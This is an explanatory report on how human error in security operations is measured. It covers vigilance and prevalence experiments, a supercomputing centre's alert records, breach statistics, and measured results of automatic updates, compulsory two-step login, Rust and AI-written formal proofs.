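Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose an observer starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and her hits later drop to 69%.

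| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, if she has lost sensitivity | 69% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, if she has become more cautious | 69% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Both later cases have the same hit rate and differ only in their false alarms. This is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise decades of vigilance research that reported only detection rates. If observers rarely raise false alarms to begin with, the false alarm rate can barely fall, and a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity. In the *Cyber Vigilance* experiment, false alarms were below 1%, and the researchers did not analyse them further. They attributed the late drop in detection to exhausted mental resources, but their data fit growing caution equally well.

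The remedy depends on the cause. Rest or a slower pace should help an observer whose sensitivity has dropped, but may do little for one who has noticed that attacks are rare and has sensibly begun to doubt borderline cases. Different instructions, different rewards or a larger share of attacks could change that observer's criterion.

A third possibility is that people sometimes stop paying attention. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested all three in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked online participants to imagine being a cybersecurity officer, and analysed results from 180 of them. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four numbers, each showing the activity on one server. The numbers came from a bell curve centred on 490 in normal conditions and 510 during an attack, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. A single reading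 of 505 was therefore only weak evidence of an attack, and participants had to judge the average of all four. Attacks made up 20% of the updates, and the session lasted 12 minutes.

The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers then fitted a model in which a participant either judged the numbers or had a lapse and guessed. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and participants became less likely to guess "attack" when they lapsed, but they became slightly more accurate at estimating the average when they were attending. Each of these changes would have moved the hit rate by only about one percentage point, and they partly cancelled out. The criterion did not change, perhaps because participants knew from the instructions that 500 was the dividing line.

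These results count against the idea that people steadily lose the ability to tell attacks from normal activity as they watch. They don't show that declines are always small. Gyles and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with single digits, where signals made up 2% of events or less and hit rates fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. In their own study, they also excluded 20 people who scored too low in any of the three four-minute blocks. They had announced this rule in advance, but it could have removed some of the people whose performance fell most.

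### What happens when a filter makes attacks rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching. In security, a good filter makes attacks rare, so people tend to miss a larger share of the attacks that get past it.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) used a simulated clerical job to test how the frequency of attacks affects people's ability to catch them. Participants handled 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so halving the rate reduces accuracy by about the same amount whether it starts at 2% or 20%. Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence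 paradox" for the finding that as automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain.

The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the antivirus company Kaspersky. At the 1% attack rate, each participant received three attacks among 300 emails, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks depends on 11 people and 33 attack emails. Three attack rates are also too few to establish the shape of a curve.

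Wei (2023) tried to repeat the finding in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, but could not. She used real emails and phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference between the groups in miss rates, sensitivity or criterion. Any difference may have been too small for the study to detect, and Wei notes that she did not account for how well participants knew English. The effect is well established in other visual searches, so it probably occurs with email too, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

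Even a large effect would rarely be a reason to filter less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm receives 10,000 emails, 500 of them attacks, and that staff miss 10% of the attacks. Fifty succeed. The firm then installs a filter that removes 400 attacks, so that attacks make up only about 1% of what staff see, and their miss rate triples to 30%. Thirty attacks now succeed instead of 50. In general, a filter that removes a share f of the attacks reduces the number that succeed as long as

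(1 − f) × m₁ < m₀

where m₀ is the share that people missed before and m₁ the share they miss afterwards. With this filter, staff would have to miss more than half of the remaining attacks before the firm was worse off. A filter that removed over 90% would help even if staff then noticed nothing. Real filters tend to remove the crude attacks first, which makes the rest harder to spot, but the same formula covers that as long as m₁ includes it.

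The paradox is a bigger problem for the firm's planning. A manager who knows that the filter lets through 20% of attacks, and that staff used to miss 10%, might multiply the two rates and expect 10 successful attacks. The firm gets 30, because people behind a good filter catch a smaller share of attacks than they did before. This is an argument for adding another automatic check, since a program's detection rate does not fall when attacks are rare, although by Axelsson's arithmetic most of its alarms would still be false. The paradox also applies to people who watch an automatic defence for its own rare mistakes.

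Another answer is to plant harmless test attacks so that people encounter attacks more often. Sawyer and colleagues suggest this for security operators, but warn that artificial signals also lead people to raise more false alarms. In his dissertation experiments, which included a simulated cyberattack, Sawyer (2015) found that people were more accurate when targets were more frequent, but also rated their workload higher.

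The time required depends on how far the organisation wants to raise the rate. The invented network from the previous section has about 1,010 alarms a day, of which 10 are genuine. To raise the share of attacks from 1% to 5%, the SOC would need to plant about 43 a day, which at five minutes each would add about three and a half hours to a daily workload of 84 hours. Raising it to 20% would take about 240 planted attacks and 20 extra hours a day. The smaller increase looks manageable, but no published trial appears to show that it makes analysts catch more real attacks.

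Planted attacks also let a SOC measure how often its analysts miss attacks, and this use doesn't depend on the prevalence effect. A SOC can't normally count the attacks it misses, because it doesn't know about them, but it can count how many planted ones its analysts find. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) uses this method to compare two versions of a SOC, one of which shows analysts more irrelevant alerts. The researchers inject the same synthetic attacks into both and compare the accuracy of the analysts' reports. With a measured miss rate, a manager could compare analysts with a program on the same cases, which is the comparison that Cranor's argument requires.

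### Overload, long shifts and lost sleep

Experiments on working analysts remain scarce. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a free platform for running them, noted that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

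There is somewhat more evidence about ordinary users. Lawson (2025) reports in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* that Milena Head's team at McMaster University in Canada found that multitasking made people worse at detecting phishing and simple cues made them much better. If the same holds for analysts, a SOC might benefit from changing what its screens show before replacing anyone. But analysts have training and tools that the users lacked, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

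There seems to be no direct experimental evidence on sleep loss and shift work among security analysts. The closest is a study of US Air Force cyber operators by Chappelle and colleagues. Guidetti and colleagues cite it for working days of ten and a half hours with very few breaks, and for clinically significant levels of stress and burnout, but it did not measure how many attacks the operators missed. Tiredness impairs attention in other jobs, and it would be surprising if analysts were an exception, but these experiments don't show whether analysts in the last hour of a night shift miss 1% or 20% of the attacks they would otherwise detect. A SOC that already plants test attacks could find out by comparing how many its analysts catch at the start and end of the night.

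## What records from security teams and breaches show about human error

Security teams seldom publish their records, which are sensitive. One exception is the security operations centre (SOC) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a University of Illinois research centre with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and compared them with the SOC's reports on successful attacks.

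The centre is not typical. Scientists elsewhere need to use its computers, so parts of its network are open to the internet and logins from other continents are normal. A bank's counts would look different. The counts are also a minimum for this SOC, because they cover alerts from only one tool. The researchers could not obtain the other alerts that the SOC's nine members received, such as those from software on individual machines.

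### What set off the alerts

With help from two of the SOC's analysts, Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring software had failed to log something. About 1.4 million concerned websites that partner organisations kept on the centre's machines under their own names, an arrangement that can look like a sign of a break-in. Even with the analysts' help, the researchers could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts, which may include undetected attacks.

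The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one noisy break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 12 and 1. Without the noisy break-in, the share would have been about one alert in 1.1 million instead of one in 13,000. Analysts had three known successful attacks to find in 19 months, so attacks were far rarer than in any of the laboratory experiments on attention.

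### What automatic blocking removed

In 2020 the SOC began using a black hole router, which discards traffic from an address once it matches a rule the SOC considers highly reliable. Nobody approves individual blocks. In the later period the router handled 6.47 million alerts, 44.9% of the total. About 97% of the failed attacks it blocked were scans, in which a program tries many addresses or ports to see which respond.

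Benign triggers, which have a legitimate explanation, made up 17.5 of those 44.9 percentage points, or about 39% of the blocked alerts (2.5 million of 6.47 million).

This high error rate counts alerts, not people or addresses, so it may overstate the harm. One hired tester's scanner can set off a huge number of alerts, and blocking it does little harm beyond perhaps spoiling the test. Yang and colleagues give such scans as an example of the harmless activity that the router blocked. They do not break down the 2.5 million further or report whether the blocks interrupted anyone's work, so we don't know how much damage the defence itself did.

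The true share is probably higher than 39%, because the researchers treated a blocked alert as a failed attack unless they had clear evidence of a legitimate cause. The most persistent apparent attacker in their data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the router and had not documented.

The number of alerts also fell, from about 135,000 a day before the router to about 25,000 a day afterwards. The router didn't directly cause this drop of more than 80%, because the 25,000 still include the alerts it handled. Subtracting those leaves 13,764 a day for people, about 121,000 fewer than before. The router directly accounted for about 11,200 of that reduction.

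Other things had changed too. In early 2018 a new variant of Mirai, malicious software that hijacks devices and uses them to attack others, had flooded the centre with scans and pushed up the earlier average. The SOC had also refined its rules so that they raised fewer alerts. Blocking may also have reduced alerts indirectly, since a blocked address cannot set off more of them, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate this effect from the other changes.

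After blocking, 13,764 alerts a day remained, more than 1,500 for each member of the SOC. At five minutes each, they would have taken over 1,100 hours a day. Blocking spared the analysts a lot of dull material, but it still left more alerts than they could handle.

### How the SOC found successful attacks

The SOC's reports describe 227 successful attacks since 2002, though many lack details. The SOC knew both when the attack began and when somebody discovered it in 96 cases, and in 66% of those, somebody discovered the attack the day it began. Since 2011, after the SOC had hired more people and improved its monitoring, almost every attack has been discovered the same day.

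Discoveries of attacks peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays, although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer people at night. This pattern would fit tired night analysts missing things, but it would equally fit a shortage of analysts, or users reporting problems when they get to work. The hour of discovery is known for only 91 attacks in two decades, too few to tell which explanation is right. The explanation may not matter much for automation, because a program works the same way at any hour.

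Eleven of the successful attacks happened in years for which Yang and colleagues had alerts, and four of these raised no relevant network alert. In all four, the attacker had taken over a real user's account, and on an open network an intruder with a valid login looks like a scientist working from abroad. Users noticed two of these attacks, and the SOC learned of the other two from other sources, such as a mailing list for network administrators. An analyst who read every network alert without making a mistake would still have missed all four, as would a machine that acted on the same alerts.

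An automatic rule at an earlier point, the login, might have done more. The centre told users to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but relied on them to do it. The login system could have enforced the policy automatically by refusing anyone without the second proof.

Automation also made some of the later investigation harder. To limit the number of alerts, the monitoring software merged an attacker's scans into one alert and left out the list of machines scanned. Investigators then had to recover the list from much larger connection logs, which the SOC could keep for only two years. In the 28 cases with usable dates, the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average.

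### The database break-in of November 2021

In the noisy break-in, blocking, alerts and analysts worked together. On 9 November 2021 an intruder tried to connect to several of the centre's servers and failed. At 03:42 the next morning, the intruder reached a server running PostgreSQL, a common database program. The database accepted connections from the internet, and one of its usernames had no password. By 03:44, before any alert had appeared, the intruder was downloading three files to the server, at least one of them malicious.

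The first came at 03:44, when the captured server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. The intruder then used it to guess passwords on other organisations' computers. By 07:11 the server had set off 1,100 alerts, whereas a machine at the centre averaged 0.14 over four hours. An analyst then recognised the attack and cut the server off.

Meanwhile, the intruder was also scanning at least 35 other machines in the centre from outside, and the router automatically blocked those scans. But the router had no rule for a trusted server that suddenly began attacking unfamiliar machines.

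The delay of almost three and a half hours looks like human error, though Yang and colleagues do not say what kind. Nearly 17,000 other alerts came in that day. The analyst on duty may have been busy with something else or may have seen the relevant alerts early and doubted them, or there may have been nobody at the screen.

An automated rule that isolated any server with more than 100 alerts in an hour would probably have acted well before 07:11. But it might also have disconnected the servers that most people use, because outsiders constantly scan some of the centre's public servers and trigger many alerts. The most heavily targeted machine had 388,502 alerts over about two years, while the median was 203. To avoid this, someone would have had to think, before the attack, of separating alerts about what a server does from alerts about what others do to it.

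Faster isolation would also have come too late to prevent the break-in, although it would have protected the computers that the server went on to attack. The intruder got in because an account had no password. Yang and colleagues blame both the careless set-up of the database and the SOC's insufficient checks of its own network. A program that looked for accounts without passwords could have found this one at any time before the break-in.

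The SOC did write a new rule after the researchers studied the case. The captured server had tried the same username and password on every outside machine, and the researchers found the same pair in 3,377 other alerts about attackers trying to get into the centre. The router now blocks such attempts.

### Are false alarms the problem?

The centre's records show how many alerts had harmless causes but not how much this troubled the analysts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) provides some evidence on that. It reports a survey of 20 SOC workers and interviews with 21, from seven mostly British SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

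When the researchers asked the interviewees what they meant by a false positive, most of the examples were benign triggers. One tool correctly reported every computer with an outdated version of Java, a widely used software platform, but many companies had reasons to keep the old version and did not want the alerts. Other alarms were wrong, such as the one a furniture seller set off whenever it sold a "drop table", because those words are also a command for deleting part of a database.

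Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) got a different answer in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, where 15 of the 18 analysts and managers they interviewed said that false positives were not a major issue.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Someone who regards benign triggers as correct alerts will report fewer false positives than someone who counts every wasted investigation. The workplaces also differed, since most of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees defended their own employer, while five of Alahmadi and colleagues' seven SOCs were firms that monitor other companies' networks. Such firms know less than an in-house team about what is normal for each customer. Their analysts sometimes forward anything doubtful because they fear looking incompetent, an error caused more by the contract than by fatigue. Neither group of interviewees was a random sample, so the studies cannot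 show how common either view is.

A SOC that reduces false alarms may also miss more attacks without knowing it. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the SOC could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or revise detection rules, and found that they judged a rule mostly by how many alerts and false positives it produced. They adjusted rules more to suit the analysts' workload than to catch more attacks, and had hardly any way to learn about the attacks a rule had missed. Enforcing the same rules automatically would preserve this bias toward fewer alerts.

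Managers and analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) disagree about automation. Kokulu and colleagues found that 78% of the managers they interviewed thought their SOC had too little of it, compared with a third of the analysts. One analyst complained that managers cared more about automation than about the work, and did not realise that quality was falling. The most common complaint among all the interviewees, though, was that they could not see the whole network they were defending. In one SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts spent time on a flood of strange traffic from a new security tool. The networking team, which sat at the next desks, had installed it without telling them.

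Distrust of alarms can also keep automation switched off. In 2013, thieves stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool had spotted their malware, and Target's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could delete malware by itself, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, disabling automatic responses is common because most SOCs have seen too many false alarms to let a tool make decisions that could disrupt the business. Frequent false alarms can therefore lead analysts to discount a real alarm and managers to forbid an automatic response.

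### How often analysts are right, and whether they know why

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how often 12 analysts at a European SOC judged alerts correctly, which none of the studies above did. They chose four false alarms and two real threats from the SOC's past alerts. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why.

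The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. That is better than chance, but an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24, called the threat a false alarm four times, and gave no answer once. Security software had already stopped both threats, which may have made some analysts less careful. One wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK".

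The analysts' explanations were much weaker than their decisions. They gave 57 explanations for their correct decisions, and the researchers accepted 22, or 39%. The gap was clearest in a case about software developers' network traffic. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain that a firewall rule specifically allowed the traffic. Some of the others said it just felt normal.

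A correct decision with a poor explanation can still protect the organisation, and experienced people often know more than they can put into words. These analysts were also not used to writing out their reasons, had about five minutes per case and could not consult colleagues as they normally would, so explaining a decision well was harder in the test than in ordinary work. Weak explanations matter more if the SOC wants to automate. Somebody writing a rule needs to know why the developers' traffic is harmless, and "it feels normal" doesn't explain that. A program trained on the analysts' past decisions could copy their verdicts without an explanation, but it would also copy their mistakes.

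Even the answers treated as correct were open to argument. Moosmann and colleagues class one case, in which Windows computers check whether they are online, as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have made those checks. Researchers with weeks to prepare and access to the SOC's records classified the same case both ways, so some of what looks like analysts' error is probably disagreement about what the SOC wants to know.

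Many of the analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's register of devices, and they had not found it in time. This supports automating the search for evidence more than it supports automating the verdict. Experience did not seem to help much. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations, while the best came from people who compared several sources before deciding.

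### The "human element" in breach statistics

Most claims about human error in security rest on counts of breaches, and the best known come from the American telecoms company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data from nearly a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The report counts an incident as a breach only if someone is confirmed to have obtained data without permission, so it excludes attacks that only knock a website offline.

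Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of the breaches. The measure leaves out people who meant to do harm. The previous year's figure was 60%, a difference within the margin of error. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) gave 68% for the year before that.

It includes a good deal that few people would call an error. The security company DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition:

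| Component | Share of breaches in the 2025 edition |
| --- | --- |
| Abuse of login details | 32% |
| Social actions, such as phishing | 23% |
| Errors | 14% |
| A person's interaction with malware | 7% |

The components add up to 76%, more than the 60% total, because one breach can involve several of them. The largest is the abuse of login details, which a thief can get without any mistake by their owner, for example by breaking into another company that stored them. Errors in the ordinary sense, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open, are a small part of the total.

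The share also depends on whose breaches Verizon collects. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the "miscellaneous errors" pattern accounted for 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. People are unlikely to have become careful enough in two years to explain that drop. Over the same period, Verizon greatly enlarged its data, partly by collecting in bulk from large extortion campaigns. Adding many criminal break-ins makes mistakes a smaller share of breaches even if their number stays the same. The share involving the human element also varies by industry, from 54% in healthcare to 68% in education.

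It would be wrong to conclude that automation could prevent 62% of breaches. Suppose it would prevent a share p of the breaches with a human element and a share q of the others. Ignoring any new breaches that it might cause, the share prevented is

0.62 × p + 0.38 × q

Verizon measures the share of breaches with a human element, 62%, but not the share that automation would prevent. If automation prevented 10% of the breaches with a human element and half of the rest, it would prevent about 25% of all breaches, and three-quarters of that benefit would come from breaches in which Verizon found no human element. This scenario is plausible because software flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of the breaches where Verizon examined how attackers entered, and a machine can install a patch more easily than it can stop an employee from trusting a convincing caller.

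The 62% is also weak evidence about analysts. The breakdown describes how attackers got hold of data, so it has no obvious place for an analyst who closes a genuine alert. Verizon doesn't count the times people made the right decision, and without that count nobody can calculate the error rate that Cranor's comparison between a person and a program requires. The trade press tends to overlook these limits. For example, eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* takes the 62% as support for security awareness training, though the figure is no better evidence for training than for automation.

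### The claim that 90% of breaches come from human error

Articles and advertisements often put the share far higher, at 90% or 95%. The 95% figure appears to come from a 2014 report by IBM's security services business, which named human error as a contributing factor in over 95% of the incidents it had investigated. Its examples included poor patching, default passwords, lost laptops and clicks on infected attachments. People who repeated the figure often dropped the word "contributing", which made human error seem like the cause rather than one factor among several. The origin of the 90% figure is less clear.

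Verizon's data do not support either number. Its broad measure reaches 62%, and none of the industries mentioned above comes near 90%. But a broader definition can produce almost any figure, as the 11 attacks at the supercomputing centre show. The count below is based on Yang and colleagues' short descriptions of those attacks, but the groupings are not theirs.

| What counts as human error | Attacks | Share of the 11 |
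| --- | --- | --- |
| A faulty set-up: the missing password and a port left open | 2 | 18% |
| The above, and every account that an attacker took over | 9 | 82% |
| The above, and an insider who broke the rules to mine cryptocurrency | 10 | 91% |
| The above, and the developers' mistake behind a previously unknown flaw | 11 | 100% |

The third row gives the popular claim, but only if we assume that all seven account holders did something wrong and count deliberate rule-breaking as an error. Yang and colleagues do not say in their summary how the attackers got in. The fourth row would hold for almost any attack, since people wrote all the software and chose all the settings, at least when these attacks took place.

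The incidents in the table also need different remedies. A regular automatic check could have found the missing password and the open port. Requiring a second proof of identity might have protected most of the seven accounts. Neither measure would have stopped the insider, who had a valid account, and no patch existed for the unknown flaw. The SOC caught the insider with a detection rule its staff had written after an earlier attacker used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's servers.

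## Measured results of enforcing security automatically

Technology companies have required many millions of people to give a second proof of identity at login, and have published some of the results. The supercomputing centre left this step to its users. Other measures that remove a human step include automatic updates, programming languages that rule out memory errors, and machine-checked proofs about software. The evidence for all these measures comes mostly from companies' own records, not from randomised trials, and several of those companies sell the measure they report on.

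### Automatic updates

When a software maker releases a patch, somebody in each organisation has to notice it, decide how urgent it is, find the machines that need it and install it. Automatic updating removes most of those steps. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from figures on how slowly organisations patch now.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

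Idleness doesn't seem to explain why flaws stay open. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, which count each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the number of these cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before, and the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. But 35% were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024.

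Nine days and 43 days can both be right. Verizon probably measures the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere, while Qualys measures the time for each machine. Both figures would fit an administrator who patches nineteen servers in nine days and remembers the twentieth after 43. Automation would help a lot with a forgotten server, but less with one the administrator deliberately left unpatched because an important program runs only on the old version. The published figures don't separate these two cases.

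Verizon suggested that patching might have a "speed of light", a limit on any process that waits for people to set priorities, approve changes and schedule maintenance. The password company Passwork notes that even the best organisations patch at most 30–40% of the flaws on CISA's list in the first week, and that this maximum has barely changed in three years. Abbasi concludes that only autonomous repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap, but he gives no measured result for it.

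His own numbers also support a less bleak conclusion than the one he draws. Four years ago, about 45% of cases (31 million of 68.7 million) were still open after four weeks, so the share was falling until 2025, when the workload grew by 78%. That growth is a good argument for automation, because few organisations can hire at that rate, but one bad year doesn't prove that human patching has reached its limit.

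A direct test would compare organisations that update automatically with similar ones that update manually, and count outages as well as break-ins, since faulty updates have disabled computers. With automatic updates, people would still have to write and test the patches, keep a complete list of machines and decide which ones to exempt. Even instant updates would not protect against a flaw that attackers find before the maker does.

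### Compulsory two-step login

Two-step login, or multifactor authentication (MFA), requires a second proof of identity, often a code sent to the user's phone. Where MFA is optional, each user or administrator has to decide to turn it on, and many never do. Verizon found that only 23% of the outside suppliers it examined had fully fixed missing MFA on their cloud accounts.

In 2021, Google automatically enrolled some of its users in two-step login instead of leaving the choice to them. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that the company had enrolled over 150 million people and had required two-step login for another 2 million YouTube creators. The number of compromised accounts among those users fell by 50%.

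Kim does not say what the 50% is relative to. Her wording suggests a comparison of the same users before and after enrollment, but SC Magazine reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. If SC Magazine is right, the two groups may have differed from the start. Neowin reported that Google enrolled only correctly configured accounts. People who keep their accounts in order may be harder to attack anyway. A before-and-after comparison would avoid this problem, though attackers' habits could have changed between the two periods.

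Microsoft's estimate is much higher. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts that organisations give to their staff and customers. Microsoft cannot count the break-ins directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. So the researchers took the number of break-ins that specialists had confirmed by examining suspicious accounts by hand between April and September 2022, and divided it by the estimated share of all break-ins that the examination had caught.

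| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins the specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all break-ins caught | about 2.6% | about 0.2% |
| Estimated total of break-ins | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated risk per account | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071, or 99.2%. Much of this depends on the second row. The specialists confirmed ten times as many break-ins on accounts without MFA, and the estimate that they missed a much larger share of the break-ins on those accounts multiplies the gap by another twelve. If they had caught the same share in both groups, the reduction would still be about 90%. Each organisation also set its own MFA policy rather than being assigned one at random, and those that required MFA may have been better defended in other ways.

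A second measurement is more convincing because it depends less on who chose MFA. It covered 7,861 accounts with MFA that attackers had tried to enter using leaked passwords. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. These attackers already had the right password, so most of them would presumably have got in if the accounts had relied on passwords alone. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for a dedicated app.

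Google's 50% and Microsoft's 99% are hard to compare because they cover different users. Google's figure is closer to the effect of making protection compulsory, since it covers people who had not turned it on themselves. Google also already ran extra checks on suspicious logins to ordinary accounts, so adding a second step would have made less difference.

The benefit shrinks as attackers put in more effort. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra checks at login stopped all automated attacks, 96% of mass phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) mentions two ways around MFA: phishing, where the victim types the code into a fake page, and session hijacking, where an attacker takes over a connection after the user has logged in. Compulsory two-step login therefore removes one decision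 from users but gives them the new task of recognising when a request for a code is genuine. It may also lock some people out of their accounts, a risk that Meyer and colleagues mention but that neither they nor Kim measured.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers mostly have to prevent this themselves, for instance by checking that an incoming picture fits the space reserved for it. One forgotten check can let an attacker take control of the program. Rust is a newer language with a compiler that rejects code that could cause most of these errors. Because the compiler is the tool that turns source code into a working program, these mistakes are usually caught before the program can run.

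Google now writes much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Google (2024) projected 36 such flaws for 2024 and put their share of all Android flaws at 24%, down from 76% in 2019. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

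Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Developers find and fix flaws in old code over the years, so new code contains a disproportionate share of the flaws, and writing new code in Rust has a quick effect. Rust may not be the only cause of the decline. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ safer, which it thinks may be why the decline was steeper than its simulation had predicted.

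The density of flaws is better evidence for Rust itself. Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap. The true rate could statistically be as high as about 1.1 per million, which would still be some 900 times lower than in C and C++. A stronger objection is that people have had less time to look for flaws in the Rust code.

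That one flaw shows where people are still needed. Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, require operations that the compiler cannot check, and Rust lets programmers mark such code as "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The flaw was in the unsafe code of a program for reading images, and it let the program write past the end of its memory. Google caught it before any public release, and another automatic defence would have made it useless to attackers by crashing the program first. But an unclear crash report slowed the engineers down, so Google made the report clearer and added a training course on unsafe code.

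Writing code in Rust seems to save developers time, although security rules usually slow developers down. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and medium and large Rust changes are withdrawn after release about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain all of this, because many of the engineers write both languages, but Google may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work.

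All these figures are counts of flaws, and Google hasn't published a matching count of attacks on Android users. Memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others, so removing them may reduce harm by more than the counts suggest.

### Machine-checked proofs

Rust prevents a class of errors by restricting what programmers can write, while a proof can rule out errors in a program that already exists, even one in C. Someone states a property precisely, such as "no input makes this program crash", then writes a logical argument for it in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Until recently this was too laborious for most software. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts years although seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C.

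With AI, the proofs take much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

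The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and record any crash. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude turned the tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes and wrote proofs of them, which the program Rocq then checked. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library.

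Claude also found and patched bugs that testing had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that fuzz tests would rarely cover.

Each proof shows only that, under the stated assumptions, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A decompression library that returned an empty file every time would meet this condition unless the original test also checked the output. The assumptions include mathematical models of Linux and of one type of processor, RISC-V, so the proof does not cover the same library on a different processor. It also does not cover the library's use in a program that does several things at once.

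Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal does what a detailed specification requires. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof, while the researchers spent most of their effort on the specifications. In their words, "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The proof probably wouldn't reveal code added elsewhere in the app to copy users' messages.

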